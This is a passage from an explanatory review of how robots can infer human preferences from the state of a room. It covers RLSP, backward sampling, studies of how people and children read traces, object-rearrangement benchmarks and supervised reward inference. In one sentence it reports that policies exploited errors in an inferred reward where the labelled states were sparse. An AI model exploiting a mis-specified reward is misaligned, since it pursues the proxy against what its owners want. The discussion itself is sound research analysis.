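Backward sampling did better than rejection sampling in every comparison. On the blocks, rejection sampling was nearly useless, and for some stacks even 1,000 samples produced no path that fitted. But backward sampling's error of 0.358 is also large, so ten samples are not always enough for it.

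The reference in the table was the backward sampler's own estimate after 1,000 samples. When Chandra and colleagues instead used 10,000 rejection samples as the reference, backward sampling still did better than rejection sampling, but its error on the keys task with no key rose from 0.108 to 0.410, compared with 0.672 for rejection sampling. At least one of the references must have been noticeably inaccurate.

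The headline claim is that the new method needs 30,000 times fewer samples, ten for each goal instead of more than 300,000. The larger figure is the number that Lopez-Brau and colleagues chose to run, which may have been far more than they needed. In the grid with two doors, which is closest to their task, ten rejection samples brought the error down to 0.063. Monte Carlo errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so about sixty rejection samples should match the accuracy of ten backward ones there. The new method's advantage comes mainly from harder tasks, where forward simulations almost never reach the observed state.

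Chandra and colleagues also tried the sampler on problems with more unknowns. In one, a hungry student doesn't know which food trucks have parked on the far side of a wall. A snapshot shows the student beside the wall, walking back towards a Korean truck. The sampler infers that the student has looked behind the wall and found a Lebanese truck, but would have preferred Mexican food. RLSP assumes that Alice knows her surroundings, so it could not explain a walk she took only to learn what was there.

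Another test used a picture of a cart balancing a pole, which showed their positions but not their speeds. Rejection sampling can't work in this case because a random simulation has zero probability of reaching one exact point in a continuous space. For the backward steps, Chandra and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the physics in reverse, much as Deep RLSP does. When the pole had almost fallen, the sampler inferred that it was falling fast and that the cart was rushing to get back underneath it.

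### What it improves on RLSP

Chandra and colleagues say their method improves on RLSP in three ways. One is that it has no fixed horizon, whereas they call RLSP "highly sensitive" to its choice of $T$. That slightly overstates the problem, because RLSP still learned what to avoid when it assumed too long a horizon. Summing over all lengths is still better than guessing one when Alice is on a single journey.

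This approach helps much less with the vase. A journey begins somewhere and ends at the goal, so the observer can work out how long it probably was. Alice's years in the house have no such end point, and how much an intact vase reveals depends on how often she has passed it. A model of one trip would miss nearly all of that evidence, and to use it the robot would again need some idea of how long she has lived there.

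The most valuable of the three claims is that the snapshot can come from the middle of a plan. In the keys task, someone standing next to a green key probably wants the blue gem behind the locked door, and the sampler infers this. The original RLSP would instead infer a reward that the person had already been collecting, such as one for being on the square beside the key. It makes the same mistake with the packed boxes in Alice's living room. Letting Alice plan over an infinite horizon also fixes this mistake, so the improvement doesn't depend on sampling or on treating the unknown as a goal.

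Chandra and colleagues also claim that their method scales better because it doesn't have to "integrate exhaustively over all possible trajectories". RLSP doesn't list trajectories either, but it has to go through all the states. The sampler visits only those that could plausibly have led to the snapshot, which saves significant computation in a large house.

The sampler handles fewer states than RLSP, but it needs a separate calculation for every candidate goal. This is manageable with three gems. But if a reward has ten features and each weight can take five values, there are about 9.8 million candidates. A robot inferring how much Alice cares about vases, carpets and doors would face a list of this kind. RLSP follows the gradient instead of evaluating every candidate, so which method scales better depends on the problem.

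To avoid trying every goal, Chandra and colleagues suggest a random search over goals that uses estimated likelihoods instead of exact ones, which is valid because the estimates are right on average. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), a program instead suggests goals as it observes each move. If someone puts the block "i" on top of "n" and "k", the program might suggest "pink". If they later put a "t" on top of the "p", it lowers the probability of "pink", based on how sensible each move would have been for someone spelling that word. This method relies on seeing the moves in order. A single snapshot sometimes preserves part of that order, as when a finished stack shows which block was placed last, but a tidy living room doesn't show what was put away last.

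Chandra and colleagues also compare their method with Deep RLSP, which samples pasts too but makes little use of prior information about the starting state. Their sampler uses this information fully by multiplying each path by the prior probability of its start. It also corrects for a poor choice of previous states, provided that it can compute the forward probabilities and every possible past has some chance of being sampled. A bad guess about the past then adds noise, whereas in Deep RLSP it biases the learned reward. It might be worth weighting RLSP's backward simulations in the same way.

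### People reading cookie crumbs

Lopez-Brau and colleagues built their model to explain how people easily make guesses about an absent person from the scene left behind. In their example, anyone who sees an empty reception desk with a chewed pencil, a half-finished crossword and a phone can guess that the receptionist was restless, had little to do and will be back soon. They hypothesized that people make such guesses by reconstructing what the person did, and tested this in three experiments, each with 40 people recruited online.

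In the first experiment, participants saw 23 pictures of rooms where someone had dropped crumbs on the floor. They rated how likely it was that the person had been going to each corner and had come in through each door. The average ratings correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.94. The model's probabilities also reflected people's uncertainty. In one room, for example, the crumbs made it clear which corner the person was going to but not which door they had used.

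Lopez-Brau and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that people just pick the goal closest to the crumbs. They fitted a statistical model to the participants' answers, using the number of doors and the distances from the crumbs to the goals and doors. Its correlation with the answers was only 0.49 on pictures left out of the fitting, even though, unlike the model of reconstructed walks, it had been trained on participants' answers.

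In the second experiment, a new group drew the path they thought the person had taken. The drawings resembled the model's simulated walks, except that people drew more roundabout ones. Each participant could draw only one path per room, but the share of paths leading to each corner and door had a correlation of 0.89 with the ratings from the first experiment. If everybody had drawn the single most likely path, the shares would have been much more lopsided. Lopez-Brau and colleagues conclude that each person drew something like a random sample from the posterior.

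In the third experiment, each of 15 rooms had two piles of crumbs, and participants judged whether one person or two had been there. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.76 with the model, but with so few rooms the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 0.91. The largest mismatches were in rooms where one answer was only somewhat more likely than the other. To judge those rooms correctly, participants would have had to compare the ways one person could have dropped both piles with the ways two people could have.

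Chandra and colleagues extended this to their harder tasks, with 200 participants per experiment, and again found strong correlations. With ten samples per goal, their sampler's answers were already much like people's. On the blocks task, participants also judged which blocks the absent person had touched, and the model's probabilities followed those judgements too.

### What children understand about traces

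Children can make some of these inferences before they start school. In *The Signature of All Things*, Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger (2020) showed 35 children aged four to six pictures of dressers with different drawers left open. The children had to match the pictures to four people: one who knew exactly where an object was, one who had no idea, one who remembered halfway through the search, and one who was only playing. They could do this, even though it is harder than working out which drawers the person had opened.

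Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *What happened here?*, found that children can also learn from a missing trace. Lifting an upside-down cup full of rice spills grains that are hard to hide, but somebody could lift and replace a cup holding a few large rocks without leaving a sign. A clean table is therefore good evidence that nobody lifted the cup of rice, but poor evidence about the cup of rocks. A robot needs the same reasoning to recognize that an intact vase in Alice's way is more informative than one in a far corner.

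Older children also consider other explanations. In *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts*, Pesowski, Quy and colleagues (2020) asked 52 children aged seven to nine whether one person had copied another's design. When two designs were identical, the children inferred copying less often if the design was efficient, because two people could easily have arrived at an efficient design separately.

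Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), in *Traces of Our Past*, review this research and argue that people combine an intuitive understanding of physics with an intuitive understanding of minds. Even infants associate order with somebody having been there. But when gravity or another natural force could have produced the order, adults no longer infer this, or even infer the opposite. RLSP likewise needs the dynamics so that it doesn't attribute the dust to Alice.

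Knowing about physics and about others may not be enough to interpret the traces others leave without the ability to combine the two. Lopez-Brau and colleagues cite field research on vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators. The monkeys don't react to a python's track leading into a bush, or to a carcass that a leopard has left in a tree, even after seeing predators leave such signs.

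People probably don't rely only on reconstruction either. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point out that someone who sees a messy room can call its owner disorganised without imagining how each sock got onto the floor. This judgement is quick, but it would be unfair to Bob, who is too busy with work to tidy up.

### People and AI models as detectives

These experiments mostly compared people with a model. *Whodunnit?* (Wu, Brockbank and colleagues, 2024) used puzzles with a right answer. Participants judged which of two people in a simulated house had taken a snack from the fridge or watched television. They saw the house before and after, heard the footsteps and doors, or got both kinds of evidence. Across 20 puzzles, 90 people answered on a slider. A confident correct answer scored 100, and a slider left in the middle scored 50.

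People scored about 61 on average with one kind of evidence and about 69 with both. GPT-4, which was given written descriptions of the rooms and sounds, scored 60 and 64. GPT-4V, which was given the pictures, scored 49 and 51, no better than leaving the slider in the middle. Some of the evidence fitted either person, so nobody could have scored 100 throughout.

GPT-4 came close to people's overall accuracy but succeeded on different puzzles. Across puzzles, its accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with theirs, compared with 0.87 for a program that simulated each suspect's walk and checked whether it would leave the same evidence. In one puzzle, the crumbs lay nearer to one person, while the sounds indicated a long walk back from the fridge. People who had both clues relied on the crumbs and did worse than people who had only the sounds. GPT-4 was far more accurate on that puzzle.

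GPT-4 and GPT-4V are now several generations old. *Spot The Ball*, by Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues (2025), tested four later models by removing the ball from sports photographs and asking where it had been. People were right 20 to 34% of the time, and the models less than 17%. The models tended to guess near the players or the middle of the picture, whereas people used the players' gaze and posture.

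More recent models have done well at naming past events from physical traces. In *Time-Reversed Imaging*, Bacca, Conteras and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 scenes in which someone sat on a chair, touched or moved an object, or spread or wiped up a liquid. The models received an ordinary picture taken 30 seconds later, a thermal picture showing leftover warmth, and an ultraviolet picture showing residues such as skin oil. GPT-5 correctly named the action in 88.4% of scenes, and the action, object and material together in 78.3%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 86.9% and 76.1%. These scores can't be compared with those from the household puzzles, because the questions were different and the models were also told how long ago the event had happened.

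Bacca and colleagues also tested whether the elapsed time could come from the picture. A warm patch on a chair cools at a roughly predictable rate:

$$T(t) = T_{\text{env}} + (T_0 - T_{\text{env}})\, e^{-kt}$$

Here $T(t)$ is the temperature of the patch after $t$ seconds, $T_0$ is its temperature when the person got up, $T_{\text{env}}$ is the room's temperature, and $k$ is the rate of cooling. Solving for $t$ gives the time since the person left. The estimates averaged 27 seconds when the true time was 30, and 114 when it was 120. Using these estimates instead of the true times to reconstruct pictures of the past scene made the results only slightly worse.

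A household robot could use such traces to narrow down the horizon, which it can't do from an intact vase. But heat fades too fast to be evidence of what happened last week. With the values Bacca and colleagues assumed, a patch that starts 6 degrees above room temperature is 2.4 degrees above it after 30 seconds and only 0.16 degrees after two minutes. Slower changes, such as dust settling or flowers wilting, might cover longer periods if the robot knew their rates.

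### Whether agreeing with people means being right

A correlation of 0.94 is good evidence that the crumb model describes how people judge these pictures, but the study could not test whether the model or the people were right about where somebody was going. Lopez-Brau and colleagues designed each picture to produce a certain pattern of confidence or doubt. Nobody had walked through the rooms, so there was no true goal to check the answers against.

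The instructions also gave participants the model's assumptions: people were equally likely to enter through any door and would go straight to one of the goals. Anyone who twice failed a test on the instructions could not take part. The experiment therefore tested whether participants could reason from these assumptions. It did not test whether people actually move through rooms this way, which matters more for a robot.

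Chandra and colleagues also made the test easier by leaving out some squares where a sensible person would have had no reason to be, because repeated questions about such squares confused the participants. This is reasonable in a study of how people understand a task, but a model of sensible behaviour is most likely to go wrong on those squares, and a robot can't control where Alice is when it sees her.

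A high correlation also doesn't show that the model's probabilities are close to people's. If the model gave three goals probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and people's ratings came to 0.39, 0.31 and 0.30, the correlation would be 1, even though people saw little difference between the goals and the model put nearly all the probability on one. This matters if the robot acts only when its confidence passes some threshold.

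Agreement between the model and people also doesn't show that they use the same algorithm. Chandra and colleagues suggest that they might, since the sampler needs so few samples, and hope to test this by tracking people's eyes. *Multimodal inference through mental simulation* (Beller, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used eye tracking in a physical puzzle, in which people see and hear evidence of a ball falling into a box and have to say which hole it came from. A model that concentrates its simulations on the most promising holes matched both people's answers and where they looked. This supports the idea that people simulate selectively, though the puzzle doesn't involve inferring goals.

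The household puzzles are the best check on correctness, because each had an actual culprit. People were often unsure or wrong about who it was, and the simulation program's answers followed their mistakes as well as their successes. A robot that matched human judgement perfectly would make the same mistakes. But Alice could guess what it had concluded and correct it more easily than if its mistakes were unlike a person's.

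## Reading preferences from how objects are arranged

Someone drying dishes in a friend's kitchen can put the clean mugs next to the other mugs without working out how those got there. A robot could do the same if it had learned from many other homes how people's arrangements relate to what they want. It could then infer a preference from the observed state without simulating the past. AverageFeatures, the simplified Deep RLSP that rewards similarity to the observed state, doesn't simulate the past either, but it has no data from other homes to show which similarities matter.

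### Placing new objects among those already there

*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) introduces PARSEC, a benchmark for robots that put things away. An arrangement is a set of pairs, each an object and the surface it is on, such as a mug and the top left shelf. The robot receives the current arrangement, which may be empty, and a list of new objects. It may also receive earlier arrangements that the same person made with other sets of objects. It then chooses a surface for each new object.

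The data come from 72 people hired online. Each arranged six sets of objects in one virtual environment, such as a fridge, a pantry or a bathroom cabinet. The researchers removed objects from the 432 finished arrangements to make about 110,000 examples in which a model has to put the missing objects back where the person had put them.

These people were less consistent than the rule-following characters in some earlier datasets. One user had kept peanut butter on various shelves but finally wanted it beside the bread, with the other sandwich ingredients. That user's earlier arrangements alone leave several possible places for the jar, and the objects already on the shelves help narrow them down.

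ContextSortLM, the researchers' own model, uses a 2023 version of GPT-4. It writes rules for each earlier arrangement, merges them into one list that can give an object several proper places, and then looks for surfaces that fit both the list and the current arrangement. APRICOT, here in a version that can't ask the user questions, condenses the earlier arrangements into a single description. TidyBot takes its rules from one earlier arrangement picked at random. ConSOR takes only the current arrangement as input and has learned from other people's arrangements where objects tend to go, so it is the closest of the models to a robot with one observed state. The other three models are older and don't use a language model.

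The table gives each model's placement accuracy, the share of new objects that it put on the surface the person had chosen.

| Model | Arrangements it sees | Familiar environments | New category of environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | earlier and current | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| APRICOT | earlier and current | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| TidyBot | one earlier | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | current | 0.37 | 0.31 |
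| CF | earlier | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| NeatNet | earlier | 0.28 | – |
| CFFM | earlier and current | 0.23 | – |

Ramachandruni and Chernova conclude that using both kinds of arrangement helps. Their comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the top three models also have GPT-4's general knowledge, which ConSOR lacks, and ContextSortLM was never tested without the earlier arrangements. ConSOR's average also includes empty environments, which give it no information about the user. When eight or twelve objects were already in place, ConSOR needed about as many corrections as TidyBot, even though TidyBot used GPT-4. A well-filled shelf was then about as useful to ConSOR as a complete earlier arrangement was to TidyBot.

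Placement accuracy also counts some harmless differences as errors. Suppose a user keeps three mugs on the left shelf and three plates on the right, and a model does the reverse. All six objects count as misplaced, even though they are grouped correctly. The researchers also counted how many objects someone would have to move to restore the user's groups, regardless of which surface each group was on. On sparsely filled furniture, this number was lower than the number of misplaced objects for every model, so the models were better at grouping objects than at choosing the right surfaces for them.

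In another test, 108 people studied a user's earlier arrangements and judged which models' predictions matched that user's preferences perfectly. In environments with several types of surface, 61% accepted ContextSortLM's prediction and only 7% accepted APRICOT's. On identical shelves, APRICOT did slightly better. The judges were strangers inferring the users' preferences, so this test doesn't show whether the users themselves would have been happy.

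PARSEC leaves out the hardest part of the household robot's problem. Someone has just deliberately placed every object in it, so there is no dust, half-finished job or vase that has survived years of people walking past. In this situation, it makes sense to treat the state as a choice among arrangements, as Jeon and colleagues do.

*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) introduces APOLLO, a system that trains a small model on five earlier arrangements by one user and consults a language model only when two surfaces are nearly tied. APOLLO scored 0.61 on PARSEC, against 0.59 for ContextSortLM. The paper also introduces a somewhat more realistic dataset of whole rooms, in which some objects should stay unplaced and others are already in the wrong place. When two of ten objects were misplaced, ContextSortLM's accuracy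 fell from 0.243 to 0.229 and APOLLO's from 0.359 to 0.354. These small drops are encouraging because most homes have something out of place, but both systems' accuracy was low to begin with.

A language model generated these rooms by playing characters, and Collin and Ayub warn that the rooms are not validated data about people. One character keeps everything on low and middle surfaces, within easy reach. A model can copy that habit without inferring whether the person likes low shelves or can't reach high ones. Copying it is enough for putting away the shopping, but not for deciding whether the person would welcome a robot that can fetch things from the top shelf.

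A list of placements also doesn't show how much each one matters. The robot may learn that the peanut butter goes beside the bread, but not whether getting this right is worth a delay in bringing Alice her coffee. Without a reward, it can't weigh the placement against its instructions. *EgoAsk* (2026) includes ownership and emotional value among the things a household robot should know about objects, but pairs of objects and surfaces record neither.

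### Why people put things where they do

A robot that knew why Alice keeps her mugs by the kettle could apply the reason to a toaster it had never seen. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, propose four such reasons:

- **Spatial practicality:** the object fits naturally in that part of the room.
- **Habitual convenience:** people can easily reach the things they use often.
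- **Semantic coherence:** things that people use together, or for similar purposes, are near each other.
- **Commonsense appropriateness:** the object is where most people would expect to find it.

Sixty-three people arranged objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. In each room, they first arranged everything from scratch and then improved an existing arrangement. After each task, they rated twelve statements about how they had decided, three for each of the four reasons. A factor analysis, which groups answers that rise and fall together, found four groups that largely matched these reasons, though two statements also fitted a second group.

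People who reported more spatial, semantic or habitual reasoning were more satisfied with their arrangements. A rise of one standard deviation in the spatial or semantic score roughly tripled the odds of a higher satisfaction rating, and the same rise in the habitual score nearly doubled them. The effect of common-sense reasoning was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

People arranged the same objects very differently. Fashae and colleagues compared each pair of people by dividing the number of placements they shared by the total number of distinct placements they made. The average was 0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room. For example, two people who each place ten objects and agree on four score 4/16, or 0.25. A robot that puts everything where the average person would will therefore annoy many owners, particularly in the living room.

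To generate arrangements, the researchers wrote a scoring function between 0 and 1 for each reason and added the four scores together:

$$R(X; w) = w_1 f_1(X) + w_2 f_2(X) + w_3 f_3(X) + w_4 f_4(X)$$

Here $X$ is an arrangement and $w$ holds one person's weights, taken from the questionnaire. The function for habitual convenience, for example, is 1 minus the average squared difference between how often people use each object and how easy its place is to reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The most-used mug, with a usage of 1, has a squared difference of 0.01 on a shelf with accessibility 0.9 and 0.64 in a cupboard with accessibility 0.2. A planner then builds the arrangement one object at a time using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many ways of completing the room and devotes most of its computation to the promising ones.

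Fashae and colleagues tested the planner on four participants with different weights. It chose the same place as the participant for 80% and 90% of the objects for the two kitchen participants, and for 40% and 60% for the two living-room participants. Both living-room participants had put a throw pillow on the sofa, but the planner put it in a decorative bowl. The researchers didn't check whether each person's own weights predicted their arrangement better than someone else's, so it is hard to say how much of the accuracy came from the weights.

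Like RLSP's, the reward is a weighted sum of features, but the features describe a whole arrangement and the weights come from asking people. A robot could try to infer the weights from an arrangement it finds, but one room would often leave them ambiguous. Mugs beside the kettle are both convenient and near something people use with them, so the robot couldn't tell which of these people value, the same problem as with the train and the batteries.

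### Learning the map from behaviour to reward

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, learn a reward directly from behaviour, without assuming any rule for how people choose. They start with many tasks for which they already know the reward. Each task supplies some recorded behaviour and a set of states labelled with their rewards. One network, $f$, summarises the behaviour $\tau$, and another, $g$, uses the summary to predict the reward of any state $s$. Training adjusts both to minimise the average squared error:

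$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(s, f(\tau)) - R(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, so with enough data the networks should output the average reward of everyone who would have behaved that way. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that this happens if the networks can represent the right answer, training finds the best fit, the labelled states cover everything that could happen, and new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data. They also prove that a robot which maximises this average reward does as well as possible given what the behaviour reveals. This second proof concerns a robot that can't ask questions. A robot that could ask them would need more than the average in cases like the hall with the umbrella stand.

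In simulation, the method worked with behaviour that would mislead ordinary IRL. In one test, a robot arm had to carry an object to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal, like someone pointing. Policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, where 1 means being at the goal throughout and 0 means getting no closer to it. Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and imitation methods scored 0 or less. In another test, the demonstrating arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from its goal. Because this error was consistent, the networks learned to correct for it and scored 0.93 on a simple reaching task.

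None of these experiments used only a single state. The demonstrations of pointing lasted 50 steps and those of circling lasted 250. But the method takes sequences of observations without actions, and its definition and proof allow a sequence with only one entry, so in principle it could cover the household robot's problem. How well it would work depends on the behaviour. The last moment of a pointing gesture may be nearly as informative as the whole gesture, while one moment of circling shows a point on the circle but leaves the centre uncertain.

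In the two-step vase room, suppose that weights of −1, 0 and +1 on broken vases are equally common among the owners in the training data. The owners' average weight is then −0.61 in rooms where the vase is whole after two steps and +0.27 in rooms where it is broken. Networks trained on enough of these rooms would learn to predict these averages from a single state. Nobody would have to specify the horizon or the fact that a broken vase stays broken, because both already affect the final states in the training data.

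In the same room, if a new owner has acted for ten steps instead of two, the networks will still output −0.61. A robot that used the exact calculation with the correct horizon would assign almost all the probability to −1.

Obtaining the labels may be the greatest difficulty. On the reaching task, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.50 when the researchers cut the data from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each to 80 tasks with 100 each. Each task corresponds to a home whose owner's reward is already known. The labels also have to cover states that no owner would produce. When the labelled states missed regions that a policy might explore, the inferred reward was sometimes wrong there and the policy exploited the error.

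An earlier result suggests that good features could reduce the number of labels needed. In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) trained agents to collect apples near a simulated human, who became angry and began taking apples back if the agents took too many. An agent could scare the human away with an electric fence, but using the fence carried a penalty, so it helped to know when the human was about to turn angry. Wichers then used 50 labelled examples to train a classifier that predicted whether the human was content. The classifier ranked a random content state above a random discontented one 93% of the time when it used the agent's internal activations, compared with 80% when it used the image of the world.

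For agents that lost nothing when the human took apples, the activations were no more useful than the image, at 79%. The features of an autoencoder, the kind of network that supplies Deep RLSP's features, gave only 60%. So features that reconstruct a scene well can leave out what its occupants care about. But this was a toy world with one simple human, and the agents used what they had learned about the human to decide when to switch on the fence.

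### Cliffs without warning signs

A robot that has learned only which arrangements are common could remove warning signs from cliffs because most cliffs have none. It would also have no reason to put up a sign where one is missing.

In a robot's model of the dynamics, signs don't appear by themselves. Suppose somebody who wants a sign at a given cliff has a 30% chance of having put one up by now, and somebody who doesn't care has a 0.1% chance. Seeing a sign then raises the odds that the person wants one by a factor of 300. Seeing no sign lowers those odds by a factor of only about 1.4, because a cliff stays bare unless someone puts up a sign. Similarly, most bathrooms have no grab rail, so the one beside Alice's bath is strong evidence that somebody wanted it there.

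Models that predict placements can make this mistake because they assume people want whatever is common. Supervised reward inference can avoid it if people have labelled cliffs that have signs as better. It could also learn from labelled homes that packed boxes are temporary, which the original RLSP gets wrong, or that a mess is weak evidence of what someone as busy as Bob wants. For the vase that Alice never passed, it would fall back on how most owners feel about vases, while RLSP with a prior centred at zero learns almost nothing. RLSP could use the same average as its prior, so this advantage comes from having data about other people, not from skipping inference about the past.

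Reading the state directly needs no horizon, inverse model or hand-coded dynamics, but the training homes have to supply the information these would have provided. If Alice has a cat that jumps on the shelves, for example, an intact vase is better evidence that she has been protecting it. A robot that simulates the past can add the cat to its model, but one that reads the state directly needs to have seen enough homes with cats.

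### What data would settle the comparison

PARSEC can't show which approach is better in real homes, because nobody had used its fridges and cabinets in daily life. A fair test would give both methods the same single scan of each of many occupied homes, including some where people were about to move or had just arrived. The method that simulates the past would also get a learned model of how homes change and an estimate of how long the residents had lived there, and the method that reads the state directly would get labels from other homes.

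The test also needs evidence of the residents' preferences that neither method has used. Researchers could change a few things in each home and record which ones the residents put back. They would have to make the changes one at a time, as a recent experiment on teaching robots shows. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, simulated a robot that should avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. No model learned that only the laptop mattered when the corrections in the training data moved the robot's arm away from both objects, but one did when the corrections moved the laptop and kept the arm's path fixed. Ngui and colleagues generated these corrections themselves, so it is still unclear how real users would make them.

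The results should separate features that residents chose, features that are merely usual, such as dust or a missing grab rail, and features that are temporary. An overall average could hide poor performance on grab rails behind good performance on mugs. Repeating the test with ten, a hundred and several thousand labelled homes would show how much data the direct approach needs to overtake simulation, if it ever does. Testing the direct approach on homes unlike those in the training data, perhaps from another country, would show whether it had learned more than local habits.

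The researchers would have to ask people what they prefer as well as watch what they put back, because Bob may leave a moved lamp where it is only because he has no time. For breakages they could only ask, since few residents would let them break a vase for the comparison.
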